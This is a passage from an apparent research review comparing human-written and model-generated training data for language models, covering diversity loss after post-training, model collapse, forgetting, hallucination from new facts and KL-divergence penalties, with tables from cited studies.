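*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) compares training on several datasets' reference answers, mostly written by crowd workers, with training on GPT-4o's answers. Each training set had 1,000 examples, and models were scored on accuracy. The table shows results for a Mistral model, tested on the task it trained on and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

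| Training dataset | Same task, reference answers | Same task, GPT-4o answers | Maths, reference answers | Maths, GPT-4o answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD (reading) | 74% | 75% | 8% | 51% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 63% | 74% | 8% | 54% |
| ECQA (common sense) | 72% | 71% | 38% | 48% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 74% | 71% | 38% | 48% |

Models trained on the two kinds of answer mostly scored about the same on the task they were trained on. The large differences are in maths, which none of the four datasets teaches directly. A reference answer in SQuAD is a short phrase copied from a passage, so a model trained on such answers probably learns to reply without working anything out, and then fails at maths problems. This is the brevity effect again, this time with human-written answers. The maths scores don't depend on a model judge, so the drop is real, but it probably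 comes from the format of the answers. Human-written answers that included the reasoning might not have done the same damage.

Reference answers were worse in some comparisons, but after training on ECQA or WinoGrande, the model did better on both reading tasks if it had learned from the reference answers.

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) pairs prompts from real chatbot users with model-written answers and compares the result with Magpie, a family of datasets in which a model wrote the prompts too. At equal size, the human prompts led to higher MT-Bench scores in all three comparisons (6.54 against 6.40, 6.20 against 5.61, and 6.50 against 5.82). In the last two, the same model wrote the answers for both datasets, so only the prompts differed. A model judge gave the scores, but models wrote the answers on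 both sides, so a bias towards model-like answers can't easily explain the difference. The comparison supports keeping human text in the process, but not necessarily human answers.

### What developers do now

Developers pretrain models on a great deal of synthetic text alongside human text. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) puts the synthetic share of the smaller model's training mix at about 13 per cent, well below the 30 per cent in the experiments with rewritten text. It describes synthetic data as an addition to human-made sources rather than a replacement.

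The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger effort, in which DatologyAI, a data company, generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web text. If the larger of the two training mixes, which had 20 trillion tokens, included all of this text once, it would be about 40 per cent synthetic. Much of the synthetic text's content would still come from existing web pages.

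Post-training data, by contrast, can be mostly synthetic. In 2024, NVIDIA reported that more than 98 per cent of the data it used to align Nemotron-4 340B was synthetic. Hugging Face says it post-trained its 2025 model SmolLM3 almost entirely on data from other companies' models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

Cost is one reason to use model-written answers instead of human-written ones. Kaur and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 hours of human work for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, while their own 4,000 examples cost less than 600 dollars. Another reason is quality, at least by the scores developers usually report.

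These mixtures show that a developer can build a capable assistant with few or no human demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that human demonstrations add nothing, because one published mixture doesn't show how the same model would have performed with a larger human share. SmolLM3 also learned mainly from other models, so its training was distillation rather than a self-consuming loop. NVIDIA's figure leaves up to 2 per cent for human data, not far below the share that made a difference in Ashok and May's experiments.

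## Do post-trained models become alike, and does human data prevent it?

A single pass of post-training can make a model's answers much more alike than those of its base model, the text predictor that pre-training produces, so mode collapse doesn't require a self-consuming loop. Kirk and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF reduces variety both among the answers to one prompt and across prompts. Later studies have looked for the stage where variety disappears, and one has directly compared human-written training answers with model-written ones.

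### What the measures count and what they miss

The simplest measures of diversity count distinct n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. If twenty answers keep reusing the same phrases, few of their n-grams are distinct. These counts don't detect when answers repeat an idea in different words. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) asked models for stories and found that a fully post-trained model's stories were more varied in wording than the base model's but more similar in meaning. A length-corrected n-gram count rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the post-trained one, while a measure of differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

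Semantic diversity measures how much answers differ in meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers.

Two answers to the same prompt can have a high similarity score without sharing an idea, because they share a topic and a format. For example, "time is a river" and "time is a thief" can score as nearly identical. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.11 between answers to different prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 between answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas.

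A third approach counts the distinct answers to each prompt. A plain count gives a one-off idea as much weight as a dominant one, so researchers often use the effective number of answers,

exp( −Σ p_i log p_i ),

where p_i is the frequency of answer i. In the retirement example, this comes to 13.4 for the twenty people and 2.6 for the model. The Vendi score applies the same formula to the pattern of embedding similarities, so nobody has to label the ideas, but it inherits the weaknesses of embeddings.

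Labelling can also distort measures of diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors for time and got an effective number of 6.2. When they excluded responses that offered several metaphors, it fell to 1.9.

Researchers measure similarity between models by applying the same measures to answers from different models. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how similar different people's answers would be. These measures also don't show whether a model gives each answer as often as people do. A model could score 13.4 on the retirement prompt with presents that no human would suggest.

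### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Karouzos and colleagues followed variety through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and the intermediate versions. They tested thirteen 7-billion-parameter models on fifteen tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions on contested topics, and sampled sixteen answers per prompt. The models follow three routes from the same base model:

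- Think models learn from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO (direct preference optimization) and reinforcement learning follow.
- Instruct models start from the Think model as it stood after SFT. They train on about 2.2 million more examples, without the reasoning, from sources that include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and then go through DPO and reinforcement learning too.
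- RL-Zero models skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity and averaged over the fifteen tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
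| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT left variety 62 per cent below the base model with one dataset but only 38 per cent below it with another. The second figure is for the Instruct model, which started from the already narrowed Think model and regained some of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this recovery to the wider range of sources in the data, though they note that some of it may come from retraining a collapsed model. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning.

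DPO then removed much of the variety the Instruct model had regained, and both routes ended with about a third of the base model's variety. The choice of data therefore affected when the variety disappeared more than how much was left. Karouzos and colleagues think that keeping more of it probably requires changing the training algorithm, such as by using a loss function that preserves variety.

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers and was not worth keeping. On six tasks with checkable answers, the study measured how much of the loss remained among correct answers alone. The share was under 10 per cent on one programming benchmark, 57 to 64 per cent in maths, and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions, such as formatting rules.

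The trade-off is clearest in story writing. A model judge preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons, but the effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to 2.6. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's. It solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

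Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They made the Think models answer directly and concluded that no variety came back. That conclusion is too strong. In their own results, the finished model's diversity without reasoning doubled on summaries of Reddit posts, from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. It also more than doubled on one set of news summaries, but the judge rated those much worse, so the extra variety there may be mostly bad summaries.

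The study names only language models as teachers, so it shows that the choice of training answers matters but not what effect human answers would have had.

### Human answers against model answers

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, come closest to a direct test. They used Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 prompts with human-written answers, and had language models answer the same prompts. Then they fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on one of three sets of answers:

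- the human answers
- answers written by the Llama model itself
- answers from four models of similar size, including that Llama model, with each model answering a quarter of the prompts.

Training on the model's own answers amounts to one round of a self-consuming loop without selection.

The table compares the results. Both variety scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how little the wording overlaps, the first within a single answer and the second across answers to different prompts. Lower perplexity on human text means the model predicts people's answers better. A model judge scores quality from 1 to 5.

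| Model and training answers | Variety within an answer | Variety across answers | Perplexity on human text | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, no further training | 75.1 | 55.1 | 8.3 | 4.95 |
| 8B, its own | 73.1 | 53.7 | 11.0 | 4.92 |
| 8B, four models' | 75.5 | 53.0 | 6.9 | 4.93 |
| 8B, people's | 76.6 | 52.1 | 4.3 | 2.79 |
| 70B, no further training | 78.1 | 58.4 | 5.9 | 4.80 |
| 70B, its own | 75.8 | 55.1 | 5.9 | 4.81 |
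| 70B, four models' | 77.4 | 58.9 | 4.4 | 4.79 |
| 70B, people's | 80.6 | 61.5 | 3.7 | 3.91 |

Both models repeated themselves more within an answer after training on their own answers, and less after training on human-written ones. Length may explain part of this, because a short answer has less room for repetition. The human answers averaged 79 tokens, while the various models' averages ranged from 165 to 308.

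The scores across answers are less favourable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, training on human answers gave the lowest score of the four, but the highest for the larger model. Schaffelder and Gatt calculated these scores from samples of only 100 answers and didn't test them for significance, so the ranking could be noise. They found no significant differences in semantic diversity.

More importantly, the fine-tuned models answered each test prompt only once, so the scores measure how much a model's wording varies across many topics, not how many different ideas it produces about one topic. A model that suggested a watch for every retiring colleague could still get good scores. The most direct comparison between human and synthetic answers therefore doesn't test the retirement example.

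The perplexity results are clearer. Training on human answers made both models much better at predicting human text, while training the smaller model on its own answers made it worse. But the test answers came from the same dataset, Dolly, as the human training answers, so some of the improvement probably comes from learning Dolly's conventions, such as short answers.

Quality also dropped sharply with human data, by 2.2 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one. This drop is hard to interpret because the judge scored only answers to requests for harmful material, which are an odd sample for estimating general quality. The judge was also a Llama model, and in another test it gave human-written news summaries an average of 3.3 out of 5 and model-written ones 4.3 to 4.6. But some of the damage was real. One answer from the smaller model was a list of 52 items, nearly all the same.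 The starting models had already been through post-training, so this experiment shows how much quality is lost by returning to human answers afterwards, which may be more than the loss from including them from the start.

Training on human answers also changed how the models behaved as judges. The original 8-billion-parameter model chose a human-written news summary over a model-written one only 5 per cent of the time, but after training on human answers it did so 51 per cent of the time. The retrained judge chose summaries from every source between 49 and 51 per cent of the time, so it may have stopped favouring models because it could no longer tell good summaries from bad ones.

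### Can several models do the work of an anchor?

In Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment, using four source models did less harm than using one. Variety within an answer stayed about the same as before the extra training. The four-model data also closed about 36 per cent of the perplexity gap between the original 8-billion-parameter model and the version trained on human answers, and about 67 per cent of the gap for the 70-billion-parameter model. When the four sources were larger models, the 70-billion-parameter model matched the human-trained version's variety across answers (61.7 compared with 61.5) without the drop in quality.

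Mixing helps only as far as the models differ. If four models contribute equally, the frequency of an answer in the mixture is the average of its four frequencies:

p_mix(x) = (p_1(x) + p_2(x) + p_3(x) + p_4(x)) / 4.

If a watch appears in 60 per cent of each of the four models' answers, it also appears in 60 per cent of the mixture. If it appears in 60 per cent of one model's answers and in none of the others', its share of the mixture falls to 15 per cent, which happens to be the human frequency in the retirement example. But an idea missing from all four models' answers will also be missing from the mixture, and adding more models with the same gap won't supply it.

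How much models differ from one another therefore matters. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models to write 50 metaphors about time and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models and found only one dominant idea. The river appeared in 90 per cent of the answers and weaving in 3 per cent. When they asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, the river appeared in 80.5 per cent. An equal mixture of answers from those 15 models would also use the river about four times in five.

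Time is an extreme example, among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Their criticism of the embedding results also weakens the case for general sameness. Jiang and colleagues treat similarities above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and report that 61 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded this level, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. In Schaeffer and colleagues' reanalysis, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas also exceeded it. The rate for answers to the same prompt is still two to three times as high.

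Another of the original measurements counted how many models had written the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers to a prompt. The average was about 8. It would be 1 if no two models ever gave similar answers, and about 22 if all the models' answers were interchangeable. So the models' answers overlap but are far from identical, and mixing models can add some variety.

Neither study compares these results with human answers. The river is a very old metaphor for time, and perhaps most people would choose it too. If so, the models would match the human distribution, and a mixture that used the river less often would move away from that distribution.

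Using several teacher models can thus partly replace an anchor of human answers. It protects against the habits of a single teacher, but it can't correct habits that all the teachers share, and a developer can't identify those habits without human answers. In Olmo 3, the benefit of more sources also did not last through the next stage of training.

### Human answers and human preferences can pull apart

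"Human data" can mean answers people write or choices people make between answers. Either can make a model more human in some respect, but they may have opposite effects on variety.

If the twenty people in the retirement example write one suggestion each, the data contain fifteen ideas. SFT on these data pushes the model towards the human frequencies, including 5 per cent for each idea that only one person suggested. Familiar suggestions may win most of the comparisons if the same people choose between pairs instead. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) argues that this happens generally, because raters prefer typical text even when it is no better, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias.

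A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. With reward r and a KL penalty of weight β, reward training makes the probability of an answer proportional to p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β), where p_0 is the starting model. Suppose raters add a bonus of α · log p_0(x) for typical text. The trained model then gives

p(x) ∝ p_0(x)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r(x)/β).

The bonus has the same effect as sampling the starting model at a temperature of β/(α + β).

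Suppose a model starts with the human frequencies and people consider all fifteen presents equally good. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. The watch and the voucher rise from 15 per cent each to 47.5 per cent each, and the twelve one-off ideas together fall from 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent. A larger β would reduce this effect by penalizing departures from the starting model more strongly.

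The results of Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, fit this explanation. They measured the variety of stories after each training stage of two earlier models, OLMo and OLMo 2. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, DPO much more strongly, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had little further effect. They attribute the loss of variety to training on human preferences.

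But typicality bias is only one possible cause. The Olmo 3 Instruct model also lost a lot of variety during DPO, and a GPT model rather than a person had judged some of its preference pairs. Karouzos and colleagues point out that DPO tends to concentrate probability on a few preferred answers by design, so it could reduce variety whether people or models judged the pairs. The two studies also found most of the loss at different stages, since nearly all of the Think model's loss happened during SFT. The difference in training data may explain this, because DPO has less variety left to remove when SFT has already reduced it.

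Training on human answers may also make a model's outputs less varied than the base model's. A base model that reads "Suggest a farewell present" may continue with an advertisement, a forum thread or a list of similar questions. SFT on any set of answers teaches it to stop doing this, which lowers measured variety without reducing the range of presents it can suggest. The model could also lose ideas if the few people who wrote the demonstrations had similar habits.

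A clean test would be to fine-tune a base model on human answers alone and count the ideas it gives per prompt before and after, but none of these studies did this. The closest evidence is that Schaffelder and Gatt's smaller human-trained model scored lower across answers, but this evidence is weak for the reasons given above. Training on human answers could well reduce variety compared with the base model and still preserve more of it than training on synthetic answers would.

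### How models compare with fifty human stories

Peeperkorn and colleagues did have many human answers per prompt. They used stories from a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others write stories about it. The stories predate the wide use of language models, so people almost certainly wrote them. The team chose 53 premises with at least 50 stories each, for a total of 2,650 stories.

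The study compared the base and post-trained versions of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each version wrote 50 stories per premise, each continuing the first 20 tokens of a different human story. These human openings kept the base models on task, but they probably also made the stories more varied than they would have been if the models had written their own openings.

Two measures, recall and precision, compare the generated stories with the human ones in embedding space. The researchers draw a sphere around each generated story, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the generated stories. Recall is the share of human stories that fall inside at least one sphere. Precision is the share of generated stories that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the human stories. A model that writes only one type of good story can have high precision, but its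 recall will be low.

In all five models, post-training lowered recall and raised precision. The stories became more typical of human writing but covered less of its range. The standard chat format, which most people use with these models, usually reduced variety further.

This is better evidence of a gap between model and human writing than a comparison between models would be, but the spheres make the size of the gap uncertain. When generated stories are close together, their spheres shrink, so recall can fall faster than the number of plots. The embeddings may also reflect style as much as plot. The human stories come from Reddit users who enjoy writing fiction, and they may be more varied than stories by people in general.

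### Recovering variety without retraining

The base model learned from a large amount of human text and still has much of the variety that post-training hides. Peeperkorn and colleagues used it to guide the post-trained model while the latter writes. Their method, conformative decoding, first limits the choice of the next token to those that the post-trained model considers likely. It then scores each remaining token with

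γ · log p_post(x) + (1 − γ) · log p_base(x),

where γ sets the balance between the two models. At γ = 0.5, diversity increased significantly within prompts for every model except Llama 3.1 8B, and precision held steady or improved slightly. The gains were modest, and the developer has to run two models at once.

Rewording the prompt is an easier approach. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, such as asking the model to avoid clichés or to write as a poet. With the strongest ones, the most common idea's share of the answers that a model could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that rewording brought in more ideas.

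Conformative decoding has a similar limit, because it chooses only among tokens to which the post-trained model already gives a high probability. Suppose each retirement present were a single token and the base model knew the human frequencies. Mixing the two models equally would reduce the watch's share from 60 per cent to 49 per cent and raise the shares of the voucher and the album, but the twelve one-off ideas would still be missing.

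## Does human text protect rare knowledge or cause forgetting?

One reason to keep human-written answers in training is to preserve rare facts, which no change of prompt or decoding can restore once the model has lost them. But other research finds that training a model on text it didn't write makes it forget things it knew.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all rare knowledge alike. A model might omit the founding date of a small village, for example, for different reasons. It may have learned the date in pre-training, and later training damaged that knowledge. The date may have appeared only in one human demonstration that the developer dropped, so the model never learned it and can produce it only by a lucky guess. Or the model may know the date but leave it out, perhaps because post-training taught it to write general overviews. Someone who reads only the model's answers can't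 tell which of these has happened.

### Facts that only the human text contains

Most experiments on model collapse measure perplexity or variety. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) also tracked whether models retained particular facts. Le invented 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. In the human text, 200 of them appeared often, 800 a few times and 1,000 about once. In each of ten rounds, Le fine-tuned OPT-125M, the model from the best-known collapse experiment, on a mix of this text and samples from the previous round's model. Le then checked which city the model rated most probable for each person.

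Some chains of models restarted from the pre-trained weights in every round, while others continued from the previous round's weights. The table shows accuracy over all 2,000 people, averaged over rounds six to ten. Random guessing would score 2 per cent.

| Human share | Restarting from pre-trained weights | Continuing from the previous weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 11% | 36% |
| 30% | 19% | 65% |
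| 50% | 32% | 81% |

A model trained only on human text scored 55 per cent, but its weights were apparently reset each time. Le reports no model that kept its weights and trained only on human text, so the 81 per cent doesn't show that synthetic text is better.

More human text helped whether the model kept its weights between rounds or restarted, but keeping the weights helped more. A model that kept its weights and saw 10 per cent human text ended with slightly more factual knowledge than one that restarted and saw 50 per cent. The kept weights preserved facts from earlier rounds, so those facts didn't need to appear in the synthetic text.

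For models that restart, Le describes the share q of facts that survive with

q_(t+1) = φ + (1 − φ) · σ · q_t,

where φ is the chance that the human text teaches a fact in a given round, and σ is the chance that the synthetic text passes it on. Suppose σ is 80 per cent. With no human text, about 11 per cent of the facts remain after ten rounds, and eventually none do. If human text also supplies a random tenth of the facts in every round, the share settles at 36 per cent.

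The "human" sentences came from 16 templates, such as "X lives in Y", so the experiment tests only the supply of true statements, not anything else that people bring to their writing. It also had no run without human text.

Le also tested changing facts. When 40 per cent of the people moved in each round, the model that kept its weights and saw 30 per cent human text was right about only 28 per cent of them and gave an out-of-date city for another 21 per cent. The human text in this experiment was always current, but a store of old demonstrations would become outdated. If a tenth of the facts change per round, only about 35 per cent of the original statements are still true after ten rounds. Keeping old answers in training could therefore preserve errors as well as knowledge, although Le did not test this.

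### Facts that the model learned in pre-training

The invented people weren't in OPT-125M's pre-training data, so the experiment can't show what happens to knowledge from pre-training. Two of Le's other experiments come closer to testing this, although they measure rare words rather than facts.

Le repeated the WikiText-2 experiment with plain sampling at temperature 1 instead of beam search, and restarted from the pre-trained weights in every round. After ten rounds without human text, perplexity on human text had risen from 47 to 102. The training text still contained 59 per cent of its rare words, meaning those outside the 1,000 most frequent. Random sampling alone would be expected to leave 33 per cent. Le attributes the difference to the pre-trained weights putting rare words back. A simple word-count model, which has no pre-trained weights, kept about 20 per cent over twelve rounds,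 almost exactly the share expected from random sampling.

With 30 per cent human text, perplexity levelled off at 56 and the training text kept 81 per cent of its rare words. The 81 per cent slightly overstates the benefit of the human text, because it also counts words in the human part of the data.

Selection removed far more rare words than sampling did. When Le kept the half of the outputs to which the model assigned the highest probability, 5 per cent of the rare words survived, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. In the word-count model, favouring rare words instead preserved more of them, but it also preserved the errors around them, and the model became worse at predicting human text than it was with no filter.

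The other experiment used abstracts of research papers that appeared after OPT's pre-training, with a human share of 30 per cent. Le measured the probability that each model gave to the words of new human abstracts, relative to a model trained only on human text. On average, models that restarted gave frequent words about 81 per cent as much probability as the human-only model did, but rare words only 62 per cent. For models that kept their weights, the figure for rare words was 44 per cent and still falling after ten rounds.

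Keeping the weights helped with the invented people but hurt with rare words. Le thinks this is because the pre-trained weights contain a large vocabulary but nothing about the invented people, so restarting from them restores the vocabulary and erases whatever the model has learned since. *SIGMA*, a study of model collapse, treats inherited weights as closer to real self-consuming pipelines than restarted ones, citing the feedback between data and weights. Fine-tuning every version from the same base model is safer, at least for knowledge from pre-training.

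A developer who has saved a copy of the base model may not need human demonstrations to protect rare knowledge, since the copy preserves some of it. But that knowledge came from human text, and the base model contains nothing people have written since it was trained.

### Knowing a fact and stating it

Newer chatbots tend to state a wider range of claims than older ones. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 prompts for each topic. It used a language model to split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, grouped the claims by meaning, and calculated the effective number of claims per topic with the same formula as for the retirement presents. Variety rose with each release in every model family except Qwen.

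Still, no model matched the variety of an ordinary web search. The first 40 Google results averaged an effective 3,110 claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Giving models passages from search results made their answers considerably more varied, so human text can increase the variety of a model's answers without being in its training data.

The rising trend is evidence against the simplest account of collapse, in which each generation of chatbots knows less than the last. It doesn't rule out a loss of rare facts, because Wright and colleagues chose only topics with reasonably developed Wikipedia articles, which would exclude facts like the founding date of a small village. They also didn't check whether claims were true, so invented claims added to variety just as true ones did. Small models scored higher for variety than large ones, which might partly reflect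 more mistakes, although Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so vary their answers less.

The study measures what models tend to output, which may not include everything they learned. The study's sampling settings also excluded the least likely tokens, which probably kept some rare claims out of the output.

### Why text from elsewhere can cause forgetting

SFT pushes hardest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The push on each training token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 90 per cent gets a push of 0.1, and one at 1 per cent gets a push of 0.99. An answer in somebody else's style contains many unlikely tokens, and training on it changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks.

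When a model trains on fresh samples of its own output, called on-policy data, the updates cancel out on average unless someone selects among the samples. If the developer keeps only the correct ones, training pushes the model towards correct answers it already gives some of the time.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They showed Llama-2-7b-chat each reference answer, asked it to write its own version, and trained it on that version. The table compares this with training on the reference answers directly. The scores are win rates against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, where the starting model scored 66 per cent.

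| Training data | Trained on the reference answers | Trained on its own rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly | 22% | 62% |
| LIMA | 41% | 59% |
| Alpaca | 28% | 65% |

People wrote the answers in Dolly and most of those in LIMA, while an OpenAI model wrote those in Alpaca, and Alpaca did more damage than one of the human-written sets and less than the other. The damage seems to come from training a model on answers it didn't write, whether their author was a person or another model. Some of the drop is probably also due to the judge scoring long answers higher. Accuracy at school maths gives cleaner evidence. It fell from 29 to 22 per cent when the model was trained on a set of tool-use examples, but stayed at 29 when it was trained on its own rewrites of them.

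Yang and colleagues add that SPIN, the self-play method that always prefers the human answer, doesn't reduce forgetting, because the model also ends up matching the training data.

Two later studies compared SFT with reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's current outputs. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on one task and tested them on several others. Its SFT examples were correct answers from a larger Llama model. The table gives accuracy changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement.

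| Model and task | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
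| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These losses are very large for one stage of fine-tuning, and they are partly due to a high learning rate. A lower rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

Training a model on its own text can also make it forget a lot. Chen, Razin and colleagues saw this when they generated answers once from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on those. Generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data mostly solved the problem. A developer who replaces human demonstrations with a fixed set of the model's best answers may therefore still get much of the forgetting.

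Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the best predictor of how much a model forgets was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task, which measures how far the model's answers shift. It explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 per cent in language models. How far the weights moved explained only 34 to 58 per cent in the image experiment.

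An example shows why on-policy training shifts a model less. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 per cent of the time, in many different wordings. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their original proportions, the new model's KL divergence from the old one is log(1/0.4), or about 0.9. If training instead makes the model always give one correct answer that it used to give once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log(1,000), or about 6.9. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the model that diverges least from the original among those that score perfectly.

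They also built entirely correct SFT labels for the image task that were as close as possible to the original model's outputs. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT therefore doesn't inherently cause forgetting, and human answers to which a model already assigns fairly high probability should cause little of it.

The most direct evidence about human answers comes from Yang and colleagues, who trained on Dolly, LIMA and the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Chen, Razin and colleagues conclude more broadly that on-policy data are safer to learn from than internet content. That seems reasonable, but their SFT answers came from another language model. Human answers could differ more from the trained model's own answers than those did, or less on some prompts.

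Synthetic data can also protect general abilities when a developer adds a specialised skill. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on a mix of 17 per cent medical questions and 83 per cent general examples. The model averaged 39.0 on four benchmarks before training. Afterwards it averaged 39.2 with general examples built from prompts it had produced itself, and between 35.9 and 38.8 with public datasets. Two of those datasets, which Ding and Wang describe as human-written, consist largely of conversations with ChatGPT, so the comparison provides little evidence about human answers.

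### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

A human demonstration that contains a rare fact can also teach a model to invent answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of question-and-answer examples whose facts the model didn't already know. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the ones that matched its knowledge, and as it learned them, its tendency to invent answers rose linearly.

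The village example shows the likely reason. If the model has already learned the founding date, a demonstration that gives it teaches the model to state what it has learned. If it hasn't, the same demonstration teaches it to give a precise date without any basis. Later research fits this explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites one study in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar training examples were answered, and another in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites evidence that fine-tuning on facts the model would probably get right better preserves what it learned earlier.

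If models do imitate the unfamiliar examples, they could learn to admit ignorance from demonstrations in which people say they don't know. But people know different things from the model. A writer who knows the village's date will give it, and nothing in the answer shows that a model that doesn't know the date should decline.

This is a problem for the argument that demonstrations preserve rare knowledge, since the facts a model can learn only from demonstrations are the ones that carry this risk. Le's experiment doesn't establish how serious the risk is, because it made the model choose among 50 cities and didn't let it decline to answer.

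### One stage or many rounds

The forgetting studies start with an intact model, train it on a new task, and test common skills. The collapse studies run many rounds of training and look for missing content. Staying close to the current model protects well against forgetting in the first setting. Over many rounds, it also preserves the model's gaps. If an earlier version lost a village's founding date, on-policy data won't restore it, because the model generates that data itself.

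Small losses can also add up unnoticed. Suppose each round preserves 99 per cent of the rare facts a model knows. A benchmark of common skills would hardly register the change, but after a hundred rounds only 37 per cent of those facts would remain. The forgetting studies don't show whether on-policy training does better or worse than that, because their tests weren't designed to detect the loss of rare facts.

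Human text may therefore need opposite treatment in pre-training and SFT. In pre-training, it supplies facts that no model output contains, and the developer can repeat them in varied documents before teaching the model how to answer questions. Used as SFT answers, the same text may shift the model away from what it knows and encourage it to guess. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* supports this, concluding that models acquire most factual knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. Le's models learned the invented facts from plain statements, which is also closer to pre-training than to copying answers.

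This is an inference from separate experiments. None of them compared using the same human text in pre-training and in SFT, in separate runs, while tracking rare facts and invented answers over several rounds. The case for leaving human answers out of SFT is also weaker when the model has already learned their facts and assigns their wording a fairly high probability. Those answers probably cause little forgetting, though they also add few new facts.

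## How can a penalty keep a model near the human distribution?

Training a model to copy human answers can lower its scores and make it forget some of what it learned earlier. A developer can use those answers more gently by training the model to get a high judge score on its own outputs, with a penalty for moving away from the human distribution. The result depends on how the developer measures that distance and which distribution stands in for the human one.

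### Two directions of KL divergence

Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives answer y. The forward KL divergence from the human distribution is

D(p_human ‖ π) = Σ p_human(y) · log( p_human(y) / π(y) ),

and the reverse KL divergence is

D(π ‖ p_human) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / p_human(y) ).

Forward KL averages over the answers people give, so it grows without limit as the model's probability for any of them approaches zero. Reverse KL averages over the answers the model gives, so an answer the model has dropped adds nothing. Reverse KL becomes infinite when the model gives an answer that no person would.

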